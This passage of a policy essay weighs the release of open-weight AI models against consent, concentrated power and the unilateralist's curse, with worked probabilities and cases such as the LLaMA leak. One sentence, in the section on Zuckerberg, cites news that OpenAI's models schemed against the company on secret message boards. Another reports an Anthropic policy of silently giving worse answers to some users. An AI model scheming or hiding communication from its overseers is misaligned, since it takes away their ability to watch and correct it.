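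The training costs, Qwen's share of new derivatives and the trend in data sharing all support them. Longpre and colleagues found that models whose developers disclosed and shared their training data accounted for 79.3% of downloads in 2022 and about 39% in 2025. Someone who wanted to rebuild a popular model was therefore less likely to have the data for it in 2025 than in 2022, whatever hardware they could afford.

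However, the few firms change. Google, Meta and OpenAI together had 40% to 60% of downloads before late 2022 but have since become marginal. On OpenRouter, two DeepSeek models handled over half of all open-model tokens in late 2024, but a year later Aubakirova and colleagues found no model above 25%. A user who dislikes one supplier can move to another, which is a gain even if every supplier is a well-funded company.

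Defenders of open weights also point to work that closed models serve badly, usually in small languages. BLOOM covered 46 languages, and the Apertus team trained on text in more than 1,000. Both projects had public backing, which suggests that governments can supply some of the computing power that volunteers lack. South Korea's government has gone further and named five organisations to build competitive national models. Three Korean models were trending on Hugging Face at once in February 2026.

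But people who adapt models mostly don't adapt them to small languages. Laufer and colleagues found that over 75% of models with a stated language list English, while the next most common, Chinese, appears in 4.4%. Derivatives also tend to move from supporting many languages to supporting only English. People are free to adapt a model to a small language, but the market for English products seems to have shaped far more of the adaptations.

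Open weights let an organisation keep private data on its own servers. Developers in Mozilla's survey named privacy and cost as their top reasons for choosing a model. Stripe, a payments company that handles a great deal of sensitive information, moved to open models and now puts 50 million requests a day through them. But Carey reports the move as a way of saving money, with costs down by 73%, so it is better evidence that a large company can run open models itself than that privacy was Stripe's reason for doing so.

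Independent safety research is the strongest example. The interpretability studies that used EleutherAI's GPT-J needed its weights, not just an API. The researchers did not have to train a model, so the cost of training, which is central to Widder and colleagues' argument, did not keep them out. The cost of running a model might still keep researchers out. A university group that wants to study a model the size of Muse Spark Open on its own hardware must first spend about $200,000 on chips.

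## Why access to a model is not a say in its risks

A university group that buys chips to study a model, or a hobbyist who adapts one of Alibaba's, gets involved only after a company has published the weights. They can decide what to do with their own copies, but they had no say in whether everyone else should have one. Neither did people who never use AI but may be harmed by what others do with it. Critics of open release say that the decision to publish the weights is the one that matters, and that a company which calls a download "democratisation" claims credit for something it has not done.

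In *Where we are right now on open source and potential AI risk*, Marcus complained briefly that a giant company had released open models as fast as it could, apparently without any outside oversight. He claimed only that there was some chance the company had put everyone at massive risk, and he called it "terrifying" that a single company could make this decision for all of humanity. Seger and colleagues had already made a more careful case, which begins with the word "democratisation".

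### Four things people mean by democratising AI

Seger and her four co-authors, one of whom worked at Google DeepMind, found AI companies using the same phrase for four different goals.

Democratising use means making AI easier for many people to use. Microsoft meant this when it promised to put intelligence into every application. Democratising development means helping more people to design and build AI, as BigScience did with its thousand volunteers. Democratising profits means sharing the money AI makes. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, said it would be a failure if most of the value went to a handful of companies on the American West Coast. One proposal, the Windfall Clause, would require an AI firm to give away a meaningful part of its profits in any year when they exceeded a set share of the world economy, such as 1%.

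Democratising governance means giving the people whom AI affects some influence over who may build, use and share it, and how.

*Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023), a longer paper that Seger also led, assesses what publishing a model does for each goal.

| Goal | What publishing a model contributes | What it leaves undone |
|---|---|---|
| Use | Developers can fit the model to more people's needs | Most people also need a simple interface |
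| Development | More than for any other goal: anyone with the skill can study and change the model | Training a leading model still takes money, chips and staff that few have |
| Profits | Users pay the developer less, and competitors can build on the model | The developer can take other people's improvements into its own products |
| Governance | AI developers outside the big laboratories gain some influence over the direction of research | The wider public gains very little |

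Even when outsiders can help develop a model, the original developer may gain more in the long run than they do, because it can hire from a community that already knows its tools. The paper also warns against treating open-source developers as the public, since they tend to resemble each other in income, culture, gender and location. Sharing the benefits widely still requires governance because, as New Global Politics points out, someone has to decide what counts as a social benefit and who receives it.

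### From access to consent

Democratizing the use, development or profits of AI means giving more people access to something they lacked. Whether that is good depends on what they get and how it affects everyone else. Democracies often choose less access. Seger gives speed limits, gun laws and controls on medicines as examples in *What Do We Mean When We Talk About “AI Democratization”?* If the public could decide about a particular AI model, it might choose to let everyone download it or to let only certain people use it. A developer that publishes the weights and calls this democratic is assuming that the public would have chosen to publish them.

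Seger and colleagues call this a "hidden assumption". They suggest that companies that only mean "available to everyone" should say "broad accessibility" instead. They also hold that democratising governance takes priority when the goals conflict, because access is valuable only to the extent that it fits the interests and values of the people it affects.

*Towards Responsible Governing AI Proliferation* (2024) similarly argues that a company can democratise its board but not its tools, which may reach a whole population without a democratic decision or in spite of one.

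Seger and colleagues describe the aim of giving people a say as legitimacy, meaning that people accept the process as fair and well considered even if they dislike the result. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) adds a usable test: whether the risks people raise lead someone to change, suspend or abandon the system. A survey alone would fail this test because it doesn't require anyone to act on the answers.

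*A Relational Justification of AI Democratization* (Wielinga and Buijsman, 2024) argues that developers must listen to the people whose lives their systems affect in order to treat them as equals, whether or not listening improves the outcome. On this view, a developer that correctly guesses what people want still wrongs them by not asking. The paper cites a 2019 experiment by Lee and colleagues in which an algorithm divided goods among the members of a group. People thought the algorithm fairer when they could discuss the result and change it, although 80% of the groups left it as it was. Explaining how the algorithm worked did not have this effect.

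Wielinga and Buijsman admit that the participants may simply have found they could not improve on the algorithm's answer. The experiment also differs greatly from the release of a model, because a few people sharing out goods can talk to each other, but the people exposed to a published model cannot all do so.

### A model for finding drugs

Seger and colleagues give the example of an AI model that helps to discover drugs. Few people besides pharmaceutical researchers would gain much from using it, since patients need only the medicines, but someone could easily repurpose it to find new toxins for chemical weapons. If licensed researchers ran the model under supervision, and the resulting medicines went to anyone who needed them, most of the benefit would still spread widely. However, a capable researcher in a poor country might not get a licence.

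*The Axiom of Consent* (2026) offers a formula for how much agreement such a decision would need. Each affected person has a stake, which grows with their exposure to the decision's consequences. The formula divides the combined stakes of everyone who consents by the combined stakes of everyone affected. The decision counts as authorised if the result reaches a threshold, θ, which is above 0 and at most 1. The axiom itself sets θ at 1, so everyone affected must agree.

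The table applies the formula to the drug model with invented numbers. People may consent to more than one option.

| Group | Total stake | Consents to publishing | Consents to licensed access | Consents to shelving the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer and drug researchers | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Patients waiting for treatments | 30 | 15 | 30 | 0 |
| Everyone else exposed to misuse | 60 | 15 | 45 | 30 |
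| All | 100 | 40 | 85 | 30 |

With a threshold of one half, only licensed access passes, so a critic can reject open release in this case without giving every affected person a veto. With a threshold of 1, no option passes, not even shelving the model. The developer has to choose one of the options, so a rule that forbids them all can't guide the decision. *The Axiom of Consent* therefore separates the axiom from decision rules that people could put into practice.

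The formula also cannot distinguish willing consent from consent people give because their other options are unacceptable. If patients could choose only between publishing the drug model and shelving it, more of them might accept publication. Public debate about AI often presents similarly few options.

Real decisions are harder, because nobody knows the true stakes and people disagree about whom to count. Anyone in the world can download a published model, so no national electorate matches the people at risk. Seger and colleagues concede that existing democratic institutions can handle only decisions that stay within the borders of democratic societies. The drug model is also an unusually easy case. Nearly everyone can find some use for a general-purpose language model, so restricting one deprives far more people of something they want than restricting the drug model does.

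### Closed laboratories also decide alone

Howard (2023), in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, argued that restriction would be more dangerous than openness. Howard, a co-founder of the AI research and teaching group fast.ai, was replying to a white paper that proposed safety standards, and possibly licences, for the most capable models.

He wrote that nobody can guarantee a general-purpose model will never do harm, just as nobody can guarantee that of a computer or a pen. A regulator that insists on a guarantee must therefore keep the model away from the public and let people use only a narrow service. But people inside the company still have the full model. They can fine-tune it, study its weights and use it to build the next one faster than anyone else can. Their advantage grows as AI becomes more powerful. Anyone else who wants a share of it has to spend about $100 million on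 training, as he estimated in 2023, get a powerful job at one of the companies, or steal the weights.

Howard's argument is less convincing if a regulator allows an acceptable level of risk, as regulators of cars and medicines do. Such a regulator could approve the release of some models and block others. But his point about the gap between insiders and customers still holds, because it applies whenever a company keeps a powerful model to itself, with or without a regulator.

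*Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* (Konwinski, 2026) gives the example of an Anthropic policy under which the company's product could silently give worse answers to users who appeared to be training competing AI systems. Anthropic reversed the policy after researchers protested. Konwinski, who co-founded the data company Databricks, objected less to the policy than to people at Anthropic having "assumed the decision was theirs to make".

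The same words describe a company that publishes weights. Stability AI also assumed that the decision was its own, as did Meta.

Meta's recent history shows how little say the public has in whether a company releases its models openly. In 2024 Zuckerberg wrote that open source would stop power from concentrating in a small number of companies. Fortune (2025) reported that he qualified this on a podcast, saying open source might become unsafe if AI's abilities changed significantly. In 2025 he wrote that Meta would need to be "rigorous" about what it published, and Engadget's *Is Mark Zuckerberg flip flopping on open source AI?* took this as a hint that Meta would publish less. In August 2026 he announced that Meta would resume open-weight releases. Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026) reports that Meta's independent board will have the power to approve safety criteria for releases and to review whether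 each release meets them. That could be a real check on management, but the public does not choose the board.

Zuckerberg's case for resuming, like Howard's, is about who holds power. According to Fortune (2026), he argued that most other laboratories build AI for companies and governments, so if they lead, large institutions will gain at the expense of individuals. Platformer objected that he was redefining safety as a question of who holds power, even though developers may be unable to control their systems at all. It cited news that OpenAI's models had schemed against the company for months on secret message boards. This is a reason not to give everyone copies of a model, though it hardly supports trusting a closed laboratory.

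Outsiders have also struggled to gain influence over closed laboratories. In *What does it mean for AI to be democratic?*, Masley quotes an interview with Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, about an ethics board that Google set up with nine independent members. They had no legal power to block a technology and saw only what the company showed them. People soon began campaigning against one member, the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, over remarks she had made about gay and transgender people. Other members resigned, and the board collapsed within a week. By Suleyman's account, Google's parent company then became nervous about a more ambitious plan to turn DeepMind into a company with a legal duty to consider everyone its decisions affected.

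The argument from consent also applies to closed models. A company that launches a hosted model exposes people to risks without asking them, and so does a company that trains a dangerous model and fails to guard it. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* accepts this and suggests reforms that any laboratory could adopt. One is to give a special share, which can outvote all the others, to a trust governed by a representative sample of the public. Ovadya, Redman and colleagues (2024), in *Democratic AI is Possible*, propose a scale for judging how democratic an organisation's decisions are. Their examples of promising first steps come from both a company that releases open weights (Meta's Community Forums) and one that keeps its models closed (Anthropic's Collective Constitutional AI).

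It is harder to intervene after an open release than after a closed one. In *Unsafe AI or Consolidated Power*, Asawa and Gonzalez thought that a 2026 US government directive to suspend access to two of Anthropic's models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, had hurt economic growth and might not have improved safety. But the government could not have suspended access in the same way if thousands of people had already downloaded the weights. Any one developer can also publish a model's weights even if all the others hold back, a problem known as the unilateralist's curse.

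In Open Forum's *Balance of terror*, David Wroe of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute accuses Zuckerberg and his allies of offering a false choice. He argues that nobody is proposing authoritarian control, and that the opposite of unrestricted distribution is regulation by accountable, elected governments. Howard, however, expected established companies to capture a licensing board, which might then become the most powerful group in the world. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* favours regulation but accepts that capture is a risk and that companies may use safety as an excuse to hold back competitors. Neither Wroe nor Howard has enough evidence to settle whether an elected government can regulate AI without handing control to the largest laboratories.

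### Publishing without asking

People do not normally need the public's consent to publish a book or release software, and no electorate approved the open-source software that runs most websites. Howard extends this freedom to AI models, which he describes as mathematical functions that cannot cause harm until someone uses them. He would hold people liable for the harm they do with a model and require them to disclose when they connect one to sensitive infrastructure, but he would not restrict training or sharing models.

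Konwinski cites the internet as a precedent. He writes that telephone and computing companies had every incentive to close it, but people such as Vint Cerf and Tim Berners-Lee built systems that anyone could use without negotiating for permission. Whole industries that nobody had planned followed.

Masley adds a reason of principle, though he was writing about AI and data centres in general, not open weights. He imagines a town that is 80% Catholic and 10% Muslim and votes on every proposed building. It would probably reject a mosque. By the same reasoning, if a quarter of people like a product, half hate it and the rest don't care, the half should not be able to forbid it. Masley thinks democracy has to protect people who want things that most of their neighbours dislike. Seger and colleagues' rule that governance takes precedence over access could go badly wrong if "governance" meant a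 simple majority vote on every model.

Masley thinks people should have democratic control over whether their neighbours own nuclear weapons, and that they may object if AI makes extremely powerful weapons easy to obtain. Wroe points out that even Zuckerberg exempted biological threats from his case for wide distribution. Asawa and Gonzalez support open science but do not believe society would have been better off if every detail of how to build a nuclear weapon had been public.

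Most people in the debate accept both a freedom to publish and some exceptions to it. They disagree about which models are exceptions and who has to prove that a model is one. Seeking the world's consent would be absurd for the typical downloaded model, which has a few hundred million weights. The argument from consent is persuasive when a model could help someone make a weapon or attack critical infrastructure, so it depends on evidence about what each model can do.

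Liability, which Howard prefers, works better for fraud than for catastrophe. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* notes that courts may struggle to establish who caused the harm when a malicious stranger has altered or misused a developer's model. Liability can make a developer more careful before a release, but courts can enforce it only afterward.

### A copy and a consultation

Even after a well-run consultation, people depend on someone else to act on what they said. Google's ethics board could only advise the company. A person with a copy of a model doesn't depend on others in this way, because she can keep using it whatever a company or a government does to the hosted service. For someone who distrusts both the laboratories and the regulators, this independence, which no advisory panel offers, is the best argument for open weights.

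A copy of a model protects its owner from the developer but gives the owner no control over how other people use their own copies. If a man uses Stable Diffusion to make fake nude pictures of his former partner, she gains nothing from being able to download it too. Zimmermann (2026) argues more generally in *How to Fight the Broligarchy by Democratizing AI* that widespread access does not automatically give ordinary people control over how companies build AI or how others use it.

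Howard answers that most people are not malicious, so a society in which everyone has powerful AI will be better at spotting and countering threats. Wroe compares this to hoping that armed citizens will outshoot armed criminals. He adds that Cold War strategists struggled to find a stable balance between two main powers, while Zuckerberg's plan would involve 8.3 billion people. Both men are predicting how attack and defence will compare, which may depend on the kind of harm. For example, many volunteers can help repair software, but they cannot do much for the woman in the fake pictures.

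Some philosophers doubt the value of consultation for other reasons. Himmelreich (2022), in *Against “Democratizing AI”*, opposes calls for more people to take part in more decisions about AI. He argues that broad participation duplicates existing institutions, uses resources in ways that lead to injustice, and creates moral problems. He would rather make the administrative and executive parts of government more democratic. Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues (2025), in *Don’t Give up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons*, reject eight common arguments against democratising AI as mistaken, though they allow that it may have drawbacks.

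Critics of open release need someone other than the developer to answer to the public for the decision. An agency of the kind Himmelreich prefers could do that as well as a citizens' assembly could, so critics do not have to settle which is better.

### People who lose access

Withholding a model also affects people without their consent. A small firm may have to keep paying for a hosted service, and a researcher may be unable to study the model at all. By Seger and colleagues' reasoning, a company that keeps its weights private and says it is acting for the public has assumed that the public would choose restriction. They do not claim otherwise, and they write that concern about technology companies' unchecked control often leads people to call for democratic governance of AI.

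Critics can answer that a company can later release a model it withheld, as OpenAI did with GPT-2, but cannot take back one it has published. This is a strong argument for delaying the release of a single model, but a weaker one for delaying every powerful model, because a few companies could use the delay to gain a permanent lead. Howard warned that the effects of rules that concentrate power might also be irreversible.

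How much the public loses by waiting depends on what other developers do. Özcan and colleagues observe that open-weight models have been matching the abilities of closed ones within a few months. While that continues, one company's refusal to publish delays public access only briefly. If every developer refused, there would be no open models to catch up, and Howard's fear would be much more realistic.

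### What each side has to assume

Seger and colleagues' point about language, that giving people access to something is different from letting them decide about it, holds whether or not the thing is dangerous. A critic who concludes that a developer should not publish without consent must also believe that the model puts outsiders at serious risk and that some other body could decide more fairly. Without such a body, telling a developer not to decide alone is of limited use, because the developer would also be deciding alone if it withheld the model.

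People who defend publishing model weights as a remedy for concentrated power have to believe that copies weaken the leading companies. The evidence for this is mixed, since customers can change suppliers but few organisations can afford to train the next model. Defenders must also explain why reducing a company's power justifies a risk to people who will never use the model. They usually answer that concentrated power threatens those people too. This is plausible, but the developer still weighs one danger against the other on their behalf.

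### Between secrecy and open release

Asawa and Gonzalez, two academic computer scientists, think both sides have legitimate fears but poor solutions. One side wants to restrict powerful models to protect the public from misuse. The other suspects that safety warnings, sincere or not, serve to shut out competitors, and wants open models as a counterweight.

The companies that know most about the dangers also profit from rules that limit competition, so they have a conflict of interest even if they act in good faith. Outside testing doesn't solve this, because the company still decides who gets access, what testers may examine and how much of the results they may publish. Policymakers then have to rely on the companies they are supposed to regulate.

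They are just as doubtful that open weights are a complete answer. Nobody has found a way to enforce safeguards on a model once it has been widely released, and training a leading model costs more than most would-be publishers can afford. If open developers released only weaker models, they would avoid much of the danger but leave the leading laboratories as powerful as before.

Asawa and Gonzalez propose new non-profit institutions between the two, with enough computing power and staff to do leading research. These would train independent experts, advise governments and share knowledge widely, without always publishing weights. Trusted researchers could examine the inside of a company's model under agreed standards, so that the company could not choose its examiners or shut them out at will. They base the proposal on patents, which protect an inventor for a time in return for disclosure,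 and on medicine, where a company can develop a drug but cannot approve it alone.

Konwinski wants something similar, a "research commons" funded by public and philanthropic money, and he too rejects openness at all costs. He admits that even a well-funded commons would not match the budgets of the largest laboratories. He commented on a draft of the other essay, so the two essays are not independent support for the idea.

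The proposal deals best with the shortage of independent expertise. A company would find it harder to mislead a regulator advised by scientists who have trained and tested large models themselves. The main difficulty is money, because Asawa and Gonzalez note that today's leading laboratories began with similar public-spirited aims and changed because they needed so much capital. They therefore want governments, industry and philanthropists to guarantee the new institutions' funding permanently, though industry's share could bring back some of the conflicts of interest they hope to escape.

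The institutions would also have to decide which researchers to trust and what to publish. Asawa and Gonzalez would involve laboratories, academics, policymakers, funders and civil society in designing the institutions, but they don't specify who would make those decisions or how the public could overrule them. Özcan and colleagues favour a tiered scheme in which developers may publish a model only after showing that it is safe enough. Someone would likewise have to judge whether they have shown it.

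## What happens when any one of many can release

For now, each developer judges the risks of its own models. Suppose five companies could publish much the same model, and four decide it is too dangerous. If the fifth disagrees and publishes, the model becomes available despite the others' caution. The company with the most favorable view of the model's safety has decided for everyone, and it is also the one most likely to have underestimated the danger.

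The unilateralist's curse is the tendency of an action to happen too often when any one of several well-meaning actors can take it alone. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) illustrates it with examples from outside AI. In one, a wealthy landowner named Thomas Austin imported a dozen or two European rabbits to Australia in 1859. Many other people could have done so, but there were almost no wild rabbits there until he did. The descendants of his rabbits destroyed large areas of farmland.

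The second example is closer to the argument about open weights. In the late 1970s, probably only four governments knew how a hydrogen bomb worked, and all four kept it secret. Staff at the magazine *The Progressive* pieced the mechanism together and printed it because they believed secrecy let a security elite make nuclear policy without public scrutiny. Bostrom and colleagues think it may be too soon to say whether the magazine was wrong.

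### The formula

The model has N actors who all want what is best for everyone. Any of them can take a certain action, whose true value to the common good, V*, may be positive or negative. Nobody knows V*, so each actor makes an estimate, which equals V* plus a random error independent of the others' errors, and acts if the estimate is above zero.

F is the cumulative distribution of the errors, which means that F(x) is the chance of an error no greater than x. When the action is harmful, an actor rightly holds back unless the error is big enough to push the estimate above zero. The chance of holding back is F(−V*). All N actors must hold back to prevent the action, so the chance that at least one of them acts is:

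P = 1 − F(−V*)^N

Suppose the errors follow a standard normal distribution, a bell curve with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 1, and V* = −1. The harm is then about as large as a typical misjudgement. F(1) is about 0.84, so a lone actor wrongly goes ahead about 16% of the time. The chance that at least one actor does so is 50% with four actors, 58% with five and 82% with ten. Bostrom and colleagues give the figure for four actors, and the others follow from their formula.

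The group in the model goes wrong because it acts on its highest estimate. This happens even though the estimates are correct on average and nobody is greedy or reckless. Auctions have the same problem, which economists call the winner's curse. The winner is often the bidder who most overestimated what the item was worth.

The curse is weaker when an action is plainly terrible. At V* = −3, the chance that at least one of five actors would go ahead is less than 1%, though with a hundred actors it is about 13%. The curse therefore matters most for releases that sensible people disagree about, or when a great many people can act.

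Having several actors also helps when the action is beneficial. When V* = +1, a lone actor goes ahead 84% of the time and wrongly holds back the other 16%. With five actors, the action is almost certain to happen. If several developers can publish a useful model, one overly cautious company can't keep it from everyone.

### Better rules for a group

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", which says that people who want to serve the common good should become less willing to act alone, enough that the bias would disappear if everyone did the same. They could do this by sharing what they know, discounting their own optimism, or letting the group decide.

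The table compares rules for five actors, using figures calculated from the model. The last column shows the average gain per decision if true values follow the same bell curve as the errors, which makes good and bad actions equally common. Someone who always knew the true value would average 0.40.

| Rule | Harmful action (V* = −1) goes ahead | Good action (V* = +1) goes ahead | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
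| Any one may act | 58% | Over 99% | 0.21 |
| One chosen actor decides | 16% | 84% | 0.28 |
| Three of five must agree | 3% | 97% | 0.35 |
| All five share their estimates and act on the average | 1% | 99% | 0.36 |
| All five must agree | Under 1% | 42% | 0.21 |

Letting anyone act does worse than letting one chosen actor decide, but on average it still does more good than harm. That result depends on the bell curve, in which catastrophes are very rare. If some releases could do enormous harm that developers failed to notice, letting anyone act could do more harm than good on average.

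Sharing estimates gives the best results in the table but is often difficult. The actors may not know who the others are, and people who have the same facts can still disagree. The information itself is sometimes dangerous, so a developer that has found a way to get weapons advice out of a model might reasonably hesitate to send the details to its rivals.

An actor who can't consult anyone can still be more careful. Her decision matters only if everyone else has held back, because otherwise the action happens anyway. She should therefore ask how good the action looks if all the others judged it harmful. Experienced bidders reason the same way when they bid less than they think an item is worth.

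For actors who follow this reasoning, Bostrom and colleagues calculate how high an estimate should be before anyone acts on it. The threshold is 0.54 for two actors and 1 for four, if true values follow the same bell curve as the errors. By arithmetic from the model, a threshold of 1 cuts the chance that four actors take the harmful action from 50% to about 9%. The chance that they take the good one falls only from near certainty to about 94%, because just one of the four has to exceed the threshold.

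But everyone has to use the threshold. If one of the four ignores it and acts on any positive estimate, the chance of the harmful action rises to about 21%. Developers also don't express the value of a release as a single number, and they can only guess how many others are considering a release. Bostrom and colleagues concede that the method will usually be impractical.

Deferring to the group requires less calculation, since actors can keep their own opinions as long as they don't act on them. Even letting only the tallest person decide would remove the bias, though nobody would accept that rule. A majority vote is more plausible, and actors who can't hold one could try to imagine the result. Scientists have agreed to wait before. In 1974, a large group of American microbiologists paused research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. They resumed under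 guidelines agreed at the Asilomar conference the following February.

Limiting the vote to those able to act is a serious problem in AI, because a company that decided against building a dangerous model has nothing to release and so would have no vote. The voters would be mostly companies that favored the model enough to build it. Bostrom and colleagues raise this problem and consider giving a vote to everyone the action affects, but they leave the question open. They also ask whether an actor who intends to ignore the result should take part.

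A footnote in *The Unilateralist's Curse*, an earlier working paper (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013), gives a reason to leave outsiders out of some votes. Outsiders can't judge whether to publish a dangerous secret unless someone tells them the secret. This is less of a problem with model weights, because outsiders can read test results or test a hosted version without receiving a copy.

Laws can replace a vote within one country, but the problem recurs between countries because the government with the most favorable view of an action is the most likely to permit it.

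### Two restrictions that did not hold

Meta limited the LLaMA weights to approved researchers "to maintain integrity and prevent misuse", as quoted by Seger and colleagues. The restriction lasted about a week. On 3 March 2023 someone posted the model on the message board 4chan, according to Computing's *Meta's large language model LLaMA leaks online*. The post was a torrent, which lets people download a file from each other's computers. Vice observed that this was the first time a major technology company's proprietary AI model had leaked to the public, according to Fortune's *Meta's large language model leak awakens debate* (2023).

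Meta chose who received the weights, but each person it approved could then release them to everyone else. The actors in the model were therefore all the people with a copy, and their number grew with every request Meta granted. As a hypothetical example, if a company gives weights to 100 people and each has an independent 1% chance of passing them on, the chance of at least one leak is about 63%. Careful vetting of individuals may therefore not protect a widely shared file.

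Meta's vetting may not have been careful. In June 2023, US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal wrote to Zuckerberg about the leak. *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta* (2023), a press release from Hawley's office, described the vetting and safeguards as apparently minimal. In the letter (Senator Josh Hawley's office, 2023), the senators asked how Meta had assessed the risk, what it had done to prevent abuse, and how it was changing its policies now that anyone could get the model. They listed spam, fraud, malware, harassment and privacy breaches as possible misuses.

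VentureBeat's *Senate letter to Meta on LLaMA leak is a threat* reported that some experts saw the letter as a threat to open-source AI. Zuckerberg declined to comment but reaffirmed Meta's commitment to open science. The leak shows that one person could defeat Meta's restriction, but not that the world was worse off for having LLaMA. The person who posted it may not have been thinking of the common good.

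The second restriction failed without a leak. Google withheld the code for DreamBooth, a technique that fine-tunes an image generator on a few pictures of a subject so that it can make new ones. One programmer reproduced it on Stable Diffusion within 11 days, by Seger and colleagues' count. Ecosyste.ms' *Dreambooth-Stable-Diffusion*, a record of the programmer's code, gives a creation date of 6 September 2022, 12 days after the date of Google's paper.

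When Google published the method, it let anyone with the skill to write the code decide whether to release it. Many people probably had that skill, and any one of them could release the code, however many of the others agreed with Google. Google could have kept the choice to itself for longer only by withholding the paper too, which would have hidden a scientific result from everyone.

Seger and colleagues conclude from both cases that people should judge a restriction by its likely effect rather than its intended one. A restriction that lasts a week may give people some time to prepare, but a developer shouldn't count on it to keep a dangerous model private.

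### How well the model fits AI developers

The number of companies that could release a model with a given ability grows over time. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* estimates that the best closed models are about six months ahead of the best open ones, and that this gap has been stable for several years. The first company to reach a new ability can keep it private without worrying that another will release it right away. Once several companies have it, the most optimistic of them decides whether it is released.

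Before OpenAI published gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, it tested the model on the practical knowledge and troubleshooting that could help someone make a biological weapon. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that gpt-oss-120b scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's leading closed model. Two Chinese developers' open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528 and Kimi K2, did about as well. If OpenAI had withheld gpt-oss-120b, those two models would still have been available.

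Real developers' mistakes are correlated because the developers read the same papers, hire from one another and run similar tests. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) notes that people may find ways to make a model much more capable after its release than it seemed in the first safety tests. Developers that relied on such tests would then all underestimate the danger.

Shared errors make the curse milder, because actors who think alike are less likely to include a lone optimist. Suppose half of the variance in each actor's error comes from a source all five share. The chance that at least one takes the harmful action then falls from 58% to about 41%, but the chance that a majority approves it rises from 3% to about 11%. The working paper by Bostrom and colleagues cites research showing that majority voting can withstand some correlation, and in this example a vote is still better than relying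 on one actor's judgment. If the errors were identical, a vote would be no better than asking one company. A panel of developers that all use the same tests would therefore offer much less protection than its size suggests.

**Commercial motives.** The actors in the model want only the common good, but companies also want money, staff and customers. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) describes a private laboratory as maximising its profit minus the share of the harm it bears itself. If that share is small, the laboratory may publish a model that it correctly believes to be harmful.

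The formula can also include a private benefit to each company from publishing. If that benefit is 0.5, half the size of the harm at V* = −1, a lone company publishes 31% of the time instead of 16%, and at least one of five publishes 84% of the time instead of 58%. Strictly speaking, the extra risk comes from self-interest rather than the curse, but having more companies makes it worse because the release depends on whichever one has the strongest reason to publish.

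Companies that sell access to closed models have the opposite incentive, to keep their weights private. Their reluctance does not stop a more eager company from releasing its own model, and one release is enough to make the weights available to anyone. They may also withhold models that everyone would benefit from having.

**Later releases.** In the model, the outcome depends on whether anyone acts, not on how many do, so the first release of weights with a new ability matters most. Commey analyses how much a release adds when people might have found a substitute anyway. In the paper's baseline, well-equipped attackers take an average of 1.05 years to get a substitute, and ordinary defenders take 1.43. Those rates imply that a year later, the attackers' expected gain from a release is 39% of the AI model's usefulness, and the defenders' is 50%. After two years the figures are 15% and 25%.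 The rates are assumptions, not measurements, and they leave out casual wrongdoers, who may have no other way to get such a model and so may gain almost all of its usefulness.

In the model, one actor's decision to hold back often makes no difference. When ten actors could each take a harmful action, one refusal prevents it only if the other nine also refuse, which happens about 21% of the time. A developer can easily use this as an excuse to publish. But in that 21% of cases every other actor thought the action harmful, so a developer that publishes because it expects someone else to do so does the most damage when that expectation is wrong.

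The physicist Joseph Rotblat reasoned similarly about nuclear weapons. In 1939 he realised that uranium could sustain an explosive chain reaction, and he assumed, correctly, that scientists elsewhere were doing similar experiments. At first he decided to tell nobody. When war broke out, he thought the Germans were probably working on a bomb, so he told colleagues and, according to Bostrom et al., started Britain's atomic bomb project. He later concluded that he had overestimated the German threat, and left the Manhattan Project.

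OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss shows a milder version of this reasoning. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025) reports that the company approved the release partly because the model was weaker than the best closed ones, including GPT-5, which OpenAI launched two days later. This comparison is sensible to consider, but it doesn't establish whether a model is safe to publish. As closed models improve, the same standard would allow the release of increasingly capable open ones.

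### The case for people who act alone

Bostrom and colleagues doubt that following their principle would have improved history. Much of what people now regard as progress began with dissidents whom most of their contemporaries opposed. Daniel Ellsberg, for example, leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how hopeless the American position in Vietnam was, although most of the officials with access to them presumably thought he should not. In their working paper, Bostrom and colleagues admit that the principle also seems to imply that Galileo should have obeyed the Church, which they call "embarrassing".

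They offer several replies. People may remember the mavericks who were right and forget the ones who were wrong. Or earlier societies may have been so deferential that the curse usefully counteracted this, in which case removing it while people are still too deferential would make things worse. The working paper adds that humanity may have been lucky. Many separate acts of defiance could amount to a single large bet on science that happened to succeed. None of these explanations shows whether today's AI developers are too bold or too timid.

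*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a post on the forum LessWrong, uses the history to argue against the principle in most areas. Social pressure, loyalty to friends, punishment and the difficulty of finding a better way to do anything already hold back people who want to act alone, and the post argues that a general rule of conformity would slow progress further. In areas that do need caution, such as weapons technology, it argues that people already understand the danger and that well-meaning individuals are at most a small part of it. It concludes that anyone who wants to stop an action should show what specific harm it would do.

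That demand is fair, because the formula takes V* as an input and so can't show that a particular release is harmful. A company that cites the curse against a rival's model still needs evidence about that model.

The post's historical examples are less convincing. Oskar Schindler and Harriet Tubman, for instance, defied people whose aims were evil, not people who had only estimated the common good differently, so their cases fall outside the model. A commenter on the post makes the same objection about Galileo and the Pentagon Papers. Another commenter points out that if someone had not invented the machine gun, someone else soon would have, whereas some newer inventions could permanently settle humanity's future. The claim that weapons are a well-understood exception also fits AI poorly, since developers often disagree about whether a model could help to make a weapon.

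Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts the argument but thinks institutions often control the problem. A researcher who finds a promising malaria drug can pass it on despite signs of side effects, because later trials are designed to catch harmful drugs. Markets benefit from overconfident inventors, most of whom fail at their own expense. He thinks the curse matters most for rare disasters, areas with weak regulation and new technologies, and he gives future AI as an example of all three.

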